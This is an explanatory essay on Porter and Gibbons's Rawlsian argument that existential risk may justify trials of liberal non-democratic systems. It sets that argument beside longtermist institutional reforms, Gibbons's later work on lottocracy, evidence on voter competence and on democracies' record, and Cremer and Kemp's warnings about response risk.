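# Adam F. Gibbons on democracy and existential risk: the argument with J. Joseph Porter and its rivals

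## What do Porter and Gibbons argue about democracy and existential risk?

Adam F. Gibbons is a political philosopher and assistant professor at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. Gibbons received a PhD from Rutgers University in 2022 and also works with the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre. Most of the papers listed under Gibbons's name on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, are about why voters know so little, why dishonest talk is advantageous in politics, and whether epistocracy could help. Epistocracy gives more political power to citizens with more political knowledge. Gibbons's interests, according to Lingnan University's *Prof. GIBBONS Adam* page, include comparing how well institutions handle problems such as existential risk.

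In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024), J. Joseph Porter, a philosopher at DePauw University, and Adam F. Gibbons argue that the danger of human extinction or permanent ruin gives us some reason to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice. They do not name a replacement for democracy. They want justice to permit trials of some liberal but non-democratic systems, a proposal they call political experimentalism.

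### Existential risk and the original position

Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's prospects through extinction or irreversible oppression. Examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Porter and Gibbons note that most of these risks are far off, individually unlikely and hard to understand without technical knowledge. For instance, the chance that a stellar explosion ends humanity in the next century is about 1 in a billion.

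In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century much higher, at roughly 1 in 6. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's explanation that the book's estimates are meant "to show the right order of magnitude", not to be precise probabilities. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, that nuclear risk had risen and that the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, but gave no new numbers because "none of them have moved that far".

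Concern about such risks often goes with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Institutional longtermism holds that we should often judge institutions in significant part by their very long-term effects. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, think the case for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individual action. Porter and Gibbons list "long-termism" as a keyword but don't use it as a premise. They start from John Rawls, arguably the most influential political philosopher of the twentieth century, who never wrote about existential risk.

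Rawls imagined a group of people, "the parties", who must agree on principles of justice for their society without knowing who they will be in it. He called this thought experiment the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that a "veil of ignorance" hides from the parties their personal characteristics and their ideas of the good life, which keeps their judgement impartial. They keep their general knowledge of psychology, economics and politics. Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same adequate set of basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle.

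Equal political liberty, one of the basic liberties, is an equal right to vote and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons call any system that grants it a democracy. *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* reproduces two wordings of Rawls's principles. In the later one, the political liberties are the only ones whose "fair value" society must guarantee, which means roughly that citizens should be able to make equal use of them whatever their income. Porter and Gibbons would remove equal political liberty from the list of requirements.

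### The argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. The parties do not know which generation they belong to. They are all contemporaries, but for all they know they live centuries before or after us.
2. They must therefore choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
3. Basic needs come before the liberties. Rawls accepted, in a remark that Porter and Gibbons think readers often overlook, that a principle securing basic needs takes priority over the two famous ones, since rights are of little use to people in no condition to exercise them.
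4. An existential catastrophe would destroy the means of meeting those needs, and usually the people too. No generation would want its predecessors to have let that danger grow, so the parties care greatly about existential risk.
5. The parties know, as a general fact about politics, that democracies suffer from voter ignorance, voter irrationality and short-termism. These defects make it doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk.
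6. So the parties have a reason to drop equal political liberty as a requirement of justice, which leaves room for systems that might do better.

Someone who thinks we owe little to the unborn can still accept most of this. Porter and Gibbons point out that a single generation facing odds anywhere near 1 in 6 would want principles that helped it survive, whatever it thought about its descendants. This also partly protects their argument from the non-identity problem. Our choices change who will be born, so it's hard to say whom a reckless policy has wronged. Their main answer to this problem is the Rawlsian view that duties between generations come from society being a fair scheme of cooperation over time, not from the claims of particular future individuals.

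The argument depends empirically on the three defects, of which ignorance is the most familiar. Learning about politics takes time and a single vote almost never changes the outcome, so most people sensibly don't bother, and decades of surveys have found that typical voters are unsure even of how their institutions work. (Gibbons's 2023 paper, *Political ignorance is both rational and radical*, engages with critics who think that voters never make this calculation.) Ignorant voters then support harmful policies, and legislators who want their votes have an incentive to enact them.

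Porter and Gibbons explain voters' irrationality in a similar way, drawing on the economist Bryan Caplan. Thinking carefully about politics takes effort, and in a partisan circle it can lose people friends. Voters are "rationally irrational" in the sense that they have little reason to take this trouble when a sloppy belief does them almost no harm individually.

Porter and Gibbons suggest that short-termism, the tendency to favour near-term benefits over larger long-term ones, may be the most important problem. Some of its causes are psychological and affect every political system. People discount uncertain future benefits and react more to vivid dangers than to statistical ones. Democracies add other causes. Politicians who want to win the next election have reason to deliver benefits that voters can see by then, and they can push the burdens onto later generations, who cannot retaliate.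 Many politicians also depend on money from organisations with short time horizons.

All of this evidence concerns democratic politics in general, so applying it to existential risk is an inference. The paper's nearest thing to a direct test is COVID-19, which Porter and Gibbons cite as a recent case of democracies responding badly. They add that a much deadlier virus would have caught most existing non-democracies unprepared too, so the case is weak evidence that democracies do worse. Ord was disappointed during the pandemic by the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but these are expert bodies, not electorates. He also records weak spending on biodefence afterwards in Britain and the United States, which fits the charge of short-termism better.

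Porter and Gibbons know that listing democracy's faults doesn't show that anything else is better, so they offer an analogy. Forrest wants to bet on several horse races of different kinds. Betting closes in a few minutes, so he has no time to study the horses. He sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in even worse shape, but unless he has some reason to believe that, he has reason to doubt that the colt will win all the races, or any of them. The parties are in the same position. They can't inspect every possible political system, but they know democracy's faults, and social scientists have long held that the best institutions vary with a country's climate, economy, religion and customs.

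Forrest, the limping horse in the analogy, has no record of past races, but democracy does have a historical record. Porter and Gibbons do not deny that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian regimes. They answer that liberal institutions, rather than elections, may be responsible, and that the alternatives they have in mind, liberal non-democracies, have mostly never been tried. That reply is fair, but it leaves a choice between a flawed system with some successes and systems that are largely untested.

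### How much risk the argument needs

Rawls lets the parties rely only on well-established, uncontroversial general facts, which affects how much of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate they can use. Porter and Gibbons mention AI twice. They first cite misaligned AI, meaning AI whose values diverge from ours, as an example of a complex risk that nobody can understand without computer science and decision theory. They later list it among the putative existential risks whose status is open to dispute, and say the parties needn't settle the matter.

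But Ord assigned unaligned AI 1 in 10, the largest share of the total. Without it, about 1 in 15 remains. Porter and Gibbons name three risks as uncontroversial: asteroid impacts, nuclear holocaust and engineered pandemics. Ord gave nuclear war 1 in 1,000 and engineered pandemics 1 in 30, so pandemics account for nearly all of the combined risk from these three.

The argument still holds, because Porter and Gibbons need only a total risk within an order of magnitude of Ord's figure. But the kind of risk at issue changes. Asteroids and exploding stars might not threaten us for millions of years, which makes them good examples of dangers that voters will ignore. An engineered pandemic could kill current voters. Democracies may still neglect that danger, and holding elections every few years makes this more likely, but the explanation can't simply be that the victims have no vote.

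The dispute over AI has shifted since 2020 but continues. In a podcast interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now", though he granted that some bright people in the field still think it overblown. Gibbons appears to have said nothing further about AI. His two Lingnan profiles don't mention it, and none of his fourteen titles on PhilPeople concerns it.

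### What the argument leaves in place

Porter and Gibbons claim that the parties have a significant reason to reject the requirement of democracy, though they say explicitly that it may not be an all-things-considered reason. They argue that it is doubtful whether democracy *always* minimises existential risk in societies that are reasonably well off, but they do not claim that it handles the risk badly compared with the alternatives. The published claim is weaker than the one in an earlier abstract for the PPE Society's *Rust Belt PPE Workshop*, which expressed doubt that democracies mitigate the risk "optimally".

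They also set aside the argument from self-respect, which they describe as Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty. Roughly, the argument is that an equal vote publicly affirms each citizen's equal standing, and people need this affirmation to feel that their lives and plans are worth something. In a footnote, Porter and Gibbons say they believe that Rawls's non-instrumental arguments for democracy fail, and that existential risk would outweigh them even if they succeeded. They don't argue for either belief, and the paper doesn't rely on them. A reader who gives self-respect great weight could therefore accept every numbered step above and still hold that democracy is required.

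Porter and Gibbons keep the rest of Rawls's theory. The new systems must still respect liberty of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, which excludes what Rawls called "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government". In their conclusion, though, they allow that other requirements might also have to go if they turned out to hinder efforts against existential risk. This concession is larger than it looks, because one can just as easily doubt that freedom of speech always minimises existential risk, and if doubt alone is a reason against a liberty, it is a reason against most of them. For voting, Porter and Gibbons offer more than doubt, since they point to the three defects, so their argument depends heavily on how strong that evidence is.

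The argument is not utilitarian either. A utilitarian would add up well-being across the trillions of people who might one day live and weigh the interests of a few against that sum. The parties in the original position instead want to protect each citizen's fundamental interest in living a life guided by a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which requires being alive.

### Two objections on Rawls's behalf

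Rawls thought that the parties could not agree to principles they would be unable to honour once the veil lifted and they learned their place in society, a constraint he called the strains of commitment. A citizen who discovers that her neighbours have three votes each, while she has one or none, may well find it hard to honour a principle that allows this.

Porter and Gibbons reply that, for Rawls, a conception of justice breaks the constraint only if it allows social positions that fail to secure people's fundamental interests. Their revision is meant to secure those interests against catastrophe. They add that the difference principle still applies, so any political inequality would have to benefit everyone, including those with less power, who would accept it because "it has no downside".

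That last claim is hard to reconcile with experimenting. People run an experiment because they don't know how it will turn out. If justice permits only those inequalities that benefit the citizens with the lesser liberty, nobody can show beforehand that a given trial qualifies, and if it goes badly, those citizens are harmed by a choice they had less say in. Rawls's own test for restricting a basic liberty is similar, since the restriction must benefit the people whose liberty it reduces. Porter and Gibbons show that such a benefit is possible, and they call it plausible. They could say that an expected benefit is enough, but then they would need at least a rough estimate of it, and they say clearly that they don't know which systems would reduce the risk.

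Another objection is that the parties needn't deal with the problem at all. Rawls applied his principles in stages, and a constitutional convention follows the original position. Its delegates write a constitution within the limits of the two principles. They may restrain majorities through judicial review or supermajority rules where this makes the other liberties more secure. On this view, the parties could keep equal political liberty and let the delegates design safeguards against existential risk.

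Porter and Gibbons answer that democratic constitutions would give the delegates too little room to address existential risk. Actual democratic constitutions differ widely in how they restrain majorities, yet most democracies do next to nothing about it. Porter and Gibbons also don't expect much from reforms meant to make democracies plan further ahead. They then draw on Rawls's own approach to answer the objection. Rawls left it to social science to find out which constitutional devices work in which circumstances. He even declined to say whether private property or socialism is the more just economic system, because the answer depends on a country's history. Porter and Gibbons see no obvious reason why a theory of justice that can leave the ownership of industry open must settle the distribution of votes.

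The parallel is suggestive, but Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that Rawls offered independent moral arguments for democracy and nothing comparable for any economic system. The comparison therefore persuades only readers who have already set those arguments aside, including the one from self-respect. The complaint about the delegates' narrow options is stronger. Adding options can never make the best one worse, but it can introduce much worse ones, and societies would have to choose without knowing which is which. The value of experimentalism therefore depends on whether societies can learn this from experiments.

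### What an experiment could show

No society can compare political systems by waiting to see which ones survive. Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe per century, which, spread evenly, is about 4% over twenty years. The world would survive a twenty-year political trial about 96% of the time, or about 98% if the trial somehow halved the global risk, so the experimenters would learn almost nothing from surviving. One country's trial could hardly halve the global risk anyway, because existential catastrophes cross borders, and a virus engineered elsewhere could still destroy the best-governed state.

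Porter and Gibbons accept that direct comparison is impossible, so they propose studying how far a system promotes informed, rational and long-term decision-making in general. They assume that a system bad at this is unlikely to be good at handling existential risk. One candidate they mention for trial is an epistocracy, which might reduce the influence of ignorant voters or select better-informed leaders. Another is a lottocracy, which would choose lawmakers by lottery and so remove the pressure to win the next election. A hybrid, or a system nobody has thought of yet, might do better than either.

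This would let experimenters check whether a chamber of randomly chosen citizens understands a technical briefing better than an elected one does, or whether it votes to spend more on benefits thirty years away. Porter and Gibbons call the method fruitful but not definitive. A government could be excellent on pensions and flood defences and still blunder in a nuclear crisis, where speed, secrecy and luck matter more than an informed public. With no catastrophes to check against, no one can find out how well general competence predicts the ability to prevent one.

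A political system can also score well on one of the measure's three parts and badly on another. In *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (2022), Gibbons takes up the objection that politically knowledgeable citizens tend to be more biased and less open-minded than others. If that objection is right, an epistocracy could score higher than a democracy on being informed but lower on being rational, and the proposal has no rule for weighing one against the other.

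Porter and Gibbons leave others to decide how long a trial should last, what would count as success, and whether justice requires such trials or merely allows them. Who decides matters a good deal, because officials who owe their power to an experiment have an interest in declaring it a success. Gibbons has written separately about the related danger of political capture, in which those who control an institution manipulate it to stay in power. Porter and Gibbons also leave open which level of government should go first. A city council would be the safest place to start, but city councils make few decisions about engineered viruses or nuclear warheads.

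## Could existing or reformed democracies protect the future well enough?

A less drastic response to short-termism would keep elections and add institutions focused on the long term. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose four such institutions in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), a chapter of the collection *The Long View*. Gibbons commented on a draft of the chapter, and Porter and Gibbons cite it when explaining why democracies neglect the future.

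### Four institutions for the long term

John and MacAskill trace short-termism to what political actors know, what they want and what their institutions reward. Giving less weight to distant benefits because they are uncertain can be reasonable, but some errors are harder to defend. When the coronavirus appeared, for example, officials may have assumed that it would behave like SARS or MERS, though they could have forecast its course from its own reproduction and fatality rates. People are also impatient, and they favour themselves, their families and their communities, all of whom are alive now.

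Among the institutional causes, Porter and Gibbons stress elections and donors. John and MacAskill add several others, including budget estimates that stop after a few years and a news cycle that requires instant reactions. They also point out that one government can't easily bind the next. Voters have little reason to give something up now for a benefit that a later government may cancel.

Their four proposals aim at different causes.

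| Institution | Who serves | Powers | Intended effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutions inside government | Researchers, perhaps picked by professional associations so that politicians don't choose them | Set their own agenda and publish reports; perhaps require the legislature to respond | Legislators see future effects more clearly, and the public can blame those who ignore them |
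| Futures assemblies | 50 to 250 citizens drawn by lottery, serving about two years on a high salary | Call experts, set their own agenda and give non-binding advice | Members have no election to win or money to raise, and a government that ignores them risks its reputation |
| Posterity impact statements | No new body; the duty falls on whoever proposes a law | Any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years needs a published assessment | Sponsors of harmful bills face embarrassment or, in a stricter version, pay an insurance premium |
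| An upper house for future generations | Citizens drawn by lottery, some perhaps from a pool of experts | Must pass every bill before it becomes law | Members work to long-term targets, and their pensions depend on results decades later |

The first three have precedents of a sort. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which ran from 1972 to 1995, produced 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports between useful and very useful, but Congress still closed it. Ireland's 100-member citizens' assembly prompted the referendum on removing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In Britain, a bill that began in the House of Lords would require public bodies to assess the effects of their policies at least 25 years ahead.

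John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative and expect it to take decades or centuries. Its most unusual feature is the pension scheme. In one version, each house sets the pensions of members who served decades earlier, knowing that a later house will judge its own decisions, including the pensions it set. Members who want a good pension therefore have to think about what the people judging their judges will value.

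In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John develops the idea for a futures assembly, with each assembly judging the one before it. This can work if nobody knows which assembly will be the last, because then no assembly can assume that it will escape judgement. But the same mathematics also allows a corrupt chain, in which every assembly rewards the previous one no matter what the previous one did. John expects the public to abolish an assembly that behaved this way, and members who foresaw this would have a reason to behave better.

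Pensions suit gradual problems better than existential risk. Later judges, like political experimenters, can learn little from humanity's mere survival, and if humanity goes extinct, there will be no judges. So the judges would have to reward the assembly for decisions that looked good on the evidence available at the time, an option John discusses. John also suggests setting targets for existential risk "as reported in prediction markets", but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

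### The reforms that Porter and Gibbons answer

Porter and Gibbons borrow John and MacAskill's diagnosis but don't discuss their package. They answer six proposals from the wider literature:

- constitutional clauses that protect future generations
- ombudsmen to enforce those clauses
- quotas for young legislators
- votes that count for more when the voter is young
- legislative chambers chosen by lottery
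- chambers with a mandate to represent the young or future people

The last two resemble the futures assembly and the upper house. Research institutions and impact statements have no counterpart on the list.

Their main reply is that getting a democracy to plan further ahead doesn't make its voters better informed. A country that adopted the clauses and the ombudsmen might get "ignorant and irrational long-termism". Its voters could care a great deal about their great-grandchildren and still back a useless policy on engineered viruses.

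This reply is less effective against John and MacAskill, since two of their four institutions exist largely to supply information. Porter and Gibbons could answer that legislators might read the reports but would still depend on voters who hadn't. John and MacAskill hope that publicity will lead voters to punish short-sighted politicians, yet people who don't bother to learn how their government works are unlikely to study an assessment of laboratory safety. The reports would probably help most on questions where voters have no firm opinion and legislators are free to take advice. Existential risk may often be such a question because, as Porter and Gibbons themselves observe, it hardly ever appears on the ballot.

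They also object that youth quotas and age-weighted votes already breach equal political liberty, so if these reforms worked, their success would be evidence for dropping the requirement of that equality. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* (2023), John defends weighted votes on this point by arguing that everyone is young at some time, so everyone gets the heavier vote for a while and power evens out over a lifetime. But power wouldn't even out for people already old when the scheme began, and the defence wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks that citizens should be equals at each election.

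The dispute may not matter much, because John also finds little evidence that younger people vote for the long term. Studies of how heavily people discount later rewards have produced conflicting results on whether the discount rises with age, falls or stays the same. An analysis of 305 Swiss referendums found that a 20-year-old was 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote in favour of the environment. But in a survey of 1,213 Americans about pension reforms that would hurt now and bring benefits later, age made no discernible difference. People were put off by doubts about whether the reform would work and whether later politicians would stick to it. Better information and firmer commitments address those doubts, which favours John and MacAskill's approach over giving the young more votes.

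Porter and Gibbons think more highly of the chambers chosen by lottery, whose members would have time to deliberate and hear from experts, but they see two problems. One is that such bodies would have "only limited, chiefly advisory powers". This is true of John and MacAskill's futures assembly, which could only advise, but not of their upper house, which could block any law.

The objection still has some force, because the upper house is the proposal that no country is likely to adopt soon. John and MacAskill cite the commissioners for future generations in Israel (2001–2006) and Hungary (2008–2012) as signs that bodies with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. John keeps the futures assembly weak for this reason, though a footnote lists stronger powers it might one day acquire, such as forcing a vote on a bill or delaying a harmful one. Reformers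 therefore have to choose between a body that lasts and one that can overrule a government. Ireland's experience suggests that advice alone can achieve a lot, but living voters already cared about abortion, and an assembly that recommended spending billions on unlikely disasters would find it harder to win their support.

Porter and Gibbons consider the other problem they raise more important. A chamber that screened out especially ignorant or irrational citizens might do better than one that drew on everybody. John and MacAskill suggest a partial version of this, in which the upper house could draw some members from a pool of experts. But those seats would not be open to everyone, so on a strict reading of equal access to public office, this version of the house would also breach equal political liberty. So some proposals that look like democratic reforms already depart partly from democracy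 as Porter and Gibbons define it.

### Is a lottocracy a democracy?

That definition is hard to reconcile with Gibbons's later work. Porter and Gibbons adopted it for simplicity in 2024, and because a lottocracy holds no elections, they counted lottocracy among the non-democratic systems worth trying. *Does Democratic Competence Require a Commitment to Electoral Democracy?* (Gibbons, 2025) argues that even a system that chose its officials only by lottery could be "legitimately democratic".

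The later paper replies to Alexandra Oprea and Daniel J. Stephens, who hold that a competent democratic voter must know how to avoid ending electoral democracy and intend to vote accordingly. Gibbons imagines Carlos, who lives in a thriving democracy and worries about authoritarianism elsewhere. After reading the research, Carlos concludes that lotteries protect institutions from capture better than elections do, and votes for a party that promises to move gradually to a lottery-only system. Carlos wants to end elections, but it would be odd to call him an incompetent democratic voter.

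Gibbons relies on the philosopher Alex Guerrero's *Lottocracy* (2024) to show that the system Carlos wants is democratic. Guerrero judges how democratic a system is by political equality, participation, respect for people's rights over body and mind, and responsiveness. He argues that a lottocracy can do at least as well on each as an electoral democracy. Gibbons finds this convincing, though he doesn't claim that elections are undemocratic or that there is no good reason to keep them.

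The change in definition matters for the choice between reforming democracy and replacing it, though the two papers don't strictly contradict each other, since the earlier definition was a convenience. On the 2025 account, a country that tried a lottocracy would be trying another form of democracy. The trial would still conflict with equal political liberty, but it wouldn't have to rank some citizens above others, so someone who values democracy because it treats people as equals could support it.

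Such a person would find epistocracy much harder to accept, since it does rank citizens. Lotteries also already deal with the pressure to win the next election, which Porter and Gibbons treat as the main institutional cause of democratic short-termism. So the case for going further and giving some citizens more power than others has to rest mainly on voters' ignorance and irrationality.

### Can ignorant voters choose well together?

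Some defenders of democracy reply that a crowd can be wise even when its members aren't. Their best-known argument uses a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each votes sincerely and independently, with the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches one as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, that probability approaches zero.

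In an electorate of 101 voters, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are, so its accuracy is the sum of C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*) for every *k* from 51 to 101, where *p* is the probability that each voter is right and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 101. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the two results are about 99.9% and 0.1%, so a small difference in individual competence determines whether a large electorate is almost always right or almost always wrong.

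Porter and Gibbons answer that real elections don't meet the theorem's conditions. Voters influence one another, and the typical voter probably has no better than an even chance of being right on many important issues, including existential risk. Porter and Gibbons cite Caplan's evidence that voters make systematic mistakes about economics.

They need that evidence because ignorance alone wouldn't defeat the argument. If 91 of the 101 voters tossed a coin and the other ten knew the answer, the majority would still be right about 85% of the time, since random votes largely cancel out, unlike mistakes that most voters share.

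Two other arguments for the wisdom of crowds don't need the theorem. One is that a large and diverse group can together know more than a small group of experts. Porter and Gibbons accept that this sometimes happens but say that the group's members must still be minimally competent, and they doubt that electorates are. The other is that voters can take cues from parties, newspapers and better-informed friends. Porter and Gibbons reply that parties often pander to voters' misconceptions and that finding a reliable guide is itself hard work. Voters often choose guides for being entertaining or for already agreeing with them.

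Scholars disagree about how low voters' competence is. *Rethinking Citizen Competence* (2025), an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, argues that recent research, most of it on Americans, "significantly undercuts common worries about citizen competence". This complicates Porter and Gibbons's argument, which can use only uncontroversial facts. It is probably uncontroversial that many voters know little about politics, but whether they choose badly as a result is more contested.

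Porter and Gibbons have a better reply. The theorem assumes that the right answer is one of the options, and in most elections no option addresses existential risk at all, so even perfectly informed voters couldn't choose a policy that does. But this is partly a fault in how democracies set their agenda, and a futures assembly with the power to choose its own topics might help correct it.

### The record of democracies

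Democracies have a good record, whatever the theory predicts. Porter and Gibbons cite a finding by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that democracy causes economic growth, and Amartya Sen's work on why democracies are less prone to famine. Some scholars also think democracies handle climate change better.

The most direct comparison of long-term policy comes from the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which Jamie McQuilkin introduced in *Doing Justice to the Future* (2018). The index tries to measure how much a country invests or sacrifices for the well-being of later generations. According to *About the Index*, the revised version combines nine indicators, three each for the environment, the economy and society. They include forest cover, net savings and the number of pupils per primary-school teacher. A tenth indicator lowers the score of countries that produce a lot of fossil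 fuel.

The philosopher Roman Krznaric reports the results in openDemocracy's *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*. Krznaric and McQuilkin compared the 2019 scores of 122 countries, on a scale from 1 to 100, with their ratings on the Liberal Democracy Index from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. They counted a country as a democracy if it fell in the upper half of V-Dem's scale. The 60 democracies had an average score of 60, while the 62 autocracies averaged 42. Of the 25 highest-scoring countries, 21 were democracies, and of the 25 lowest, 21 were autocracies. China, which admirers often praise for its long-range planning, came 25th, well below Iceland and Costa Rica but far above the United States, which came 62nd.

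Krznaric's comparison of averages is good evidence against the idea that dictators plan better, but it doesn't adjust for income, which may explain some of the gap. In an appendix to the original 2018 study, McQuilkin reports a correlation of 0.47 between a country's score and its income per head.

Apart from indirect measures of climate policy, the index also contains nothing about existential risks such as pandemics or nuclear weapons. A country can therefore score well on the index but handle existential risk badly, or the reverse. Singapore ranks only 41st, partly because it generates little renewable energy. Yet John and MacAskill single out its Centre for Strategic Futures for making the country more receptive to unlikely but enormous dangers, including global catastrophes.

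Porter and Gibbons don't discuss the index, but their replies to the general record apply to it. They argue that liberal institutions may deserve the credit that elections get. V-Dem's ratings can't settle this, because they combine free elections with freedom of expression, equality before the law and checks on the executive. On climate, Porter and Gibbons also cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who found that democracies' advantage is at best limited to problems that are local or technically easy to solve. Existential risks are seldom local or easy to solve.

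Their second reply is that today's autocracies are the wrong comparison, since nobody can learn much from Saudi Arabia or Russia about how a liberal non-democracy would perform. But together the two replies create a difficulty, because if liberal institutions produce the good results, a trial without elections is safe only if those institutions can survive without elections. Krznaric doubts that benign dictatorships stay benign for long. Lottocracy is a milder proposal than dictatorship, but some critics think it would be easier to capture than an elected government. Gibbons's 2025 paper treats this as a complicated empirical question that nobody has yet answered.

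## Does concern about existential risk license anti-democratic politics?

A government that claims to be preventing human extinction has a powerful excuse to escape democratic control. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) warn in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk could supply that excuse. When they posted the paper, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own field. They revised the paper as a book chapter in 2024.

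### The techno-utopian approach

Their main target is what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they regard as the field's founding and still most influential framework. It combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond present human biology, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so extra happy people make the world better. Strong longtermism is the view that the very long-term future is the overriding moral priority. Given these beliefs, the possible future population is so valuable that the philosopher Nick Bostrom ranks even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives.

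Bostrom's definition of existential risk reflects this outlook. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would therefore fall into the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

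Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is indirect. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90% of 760 respondents from a transhumanist association were men. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They argue that relying on a single unusual moral view is dangerous when so much is uncertain, especially when billionaires fund much of the research and its authors advise governments. They don't claim that an unpopular view must be false.

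Cremer and Kemp think more neutral definitions don't solve the problem. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what that potential is. But nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people disagree about much else. Someone who hopes to overcome human biology may see slower technological progress as a threat, while others see faster progress as the threat. Cremer and Kemp would therefore separate the study of what could cause extinction or global catastrophe from the ethics of which futures are worth having.

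Porter and Gibbons largely escape this criticism. They define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys our ability to develop and exercise two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, so it would not be an existential catastrophe if a free society stopped inventing things. Their definition still depends on Rawls's view of what matters about people, but that view is more widely shared than the hope of filling the galaxy with digital minds.

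### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that measures taken against a catastrophe do net harm. One of their historical examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution and helped to build the present surveillance system. They also cite the Roman Republic and Weimar Germany, where emergency powers became normal before republican government collapsed.

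Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, since governments have had decades to respond to them. The United States gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. It also built up unprecedented military secrecy, which weakened public control and may have done little to stop the weapons from spreading.

Cremer and Kemp call the habit of answering disasters with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after adjusting for the disaster's severity and size. This correlation doesn't show that emergency powers cause deaths, since governments may use more of them when a disaster is already going badly, but it doesn't support the idea that they save lives either.

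Cremer and Kemp also worry about some proposals from within existential risk research. Bostrom has asked how civilisation could survive if almost anyone could build a weapon of mass destruction. One answer he discussed was for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could watch for danger and send drones or police. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could easily borrow the idea, though they don't accuse Bostrom of wanting tyranny.

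Cremer and Kemp's examples are clearer evidence against emergency rule than for elections. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and elected presidents have kept their authority to launch nuclear weapons. Porter and Gibbons could treat both as further signs that ordinary democracies handle frightening risks badly. Cremer and Kemp would answer that these decisions needed more democracy, by which they mean something more demanding than periodic elections.

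### What democratising the field would involve

Cremer and Kemp follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defines democracy as rule by the "cognitively diverse many". These people have equal decision-making power and deliberate before voting or otherwise combining their preferences. Procedures can be more or less democratic by this standard. To make the field more democratic, Cremer and Kemp would recruit researchers with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and ask the public what futures it wants. Policy recommendations would go through citizens' assemblies and await wider public approval. In an online discussion of the paper, Cremer explained that these assemblies would not replace experts, just as national assemblies on climate change don't replace the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

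Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to take it. They also expect public involvement to improve decisions by drawing on the wisdom of diverse groups, which Porter and Gibbons doubt electorates have. Finally, Cremer and Kemp see the public as a fail-safe, because they think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

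Cremer, in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), reported that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper and that some had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several people who make grants in the field replied that they welcomed such criticism. Other readers complained that the paper covered too much and often made claims without arguing for them. One objected that it never discussed how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process.

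That omission matters because most of the people with a stake in humanity's survival may not have been born yet. Barrett and Schmidt ask how compelling an ideal of democracy can be if it disenfranchises them. On this view, an assembly of living citizens that ignored the future would be undemocratic. But future people can't attend, so someone alive has to speak for them, and it isn't obvious that a small group of philosophers has a better claim to do so than randomly chosen members of the public. Rawls's original position avoids this difficulty in the choice of principles, because its parties must consider later generations without anyone voting on their behalf.

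### Who sets the aims, and who gets the votes

Porter and Gibbons do not cite *Democratising Risk*, in which Cremer and Kemp ask who should set the aims of risk research and policy. Porter and Gibbons ask instead whether justice requires a constitution to distribute votes equally.

Both could be right. If a country replaced its elected parliament with one chosen by lottery and let citizens' assemblies decide which risks matter most, Porter and Gibbons would call it a non-democracy. On Landemore's definition it might be more democratic than before, because its lawmakers would be more diverse and would have time to deliberate.

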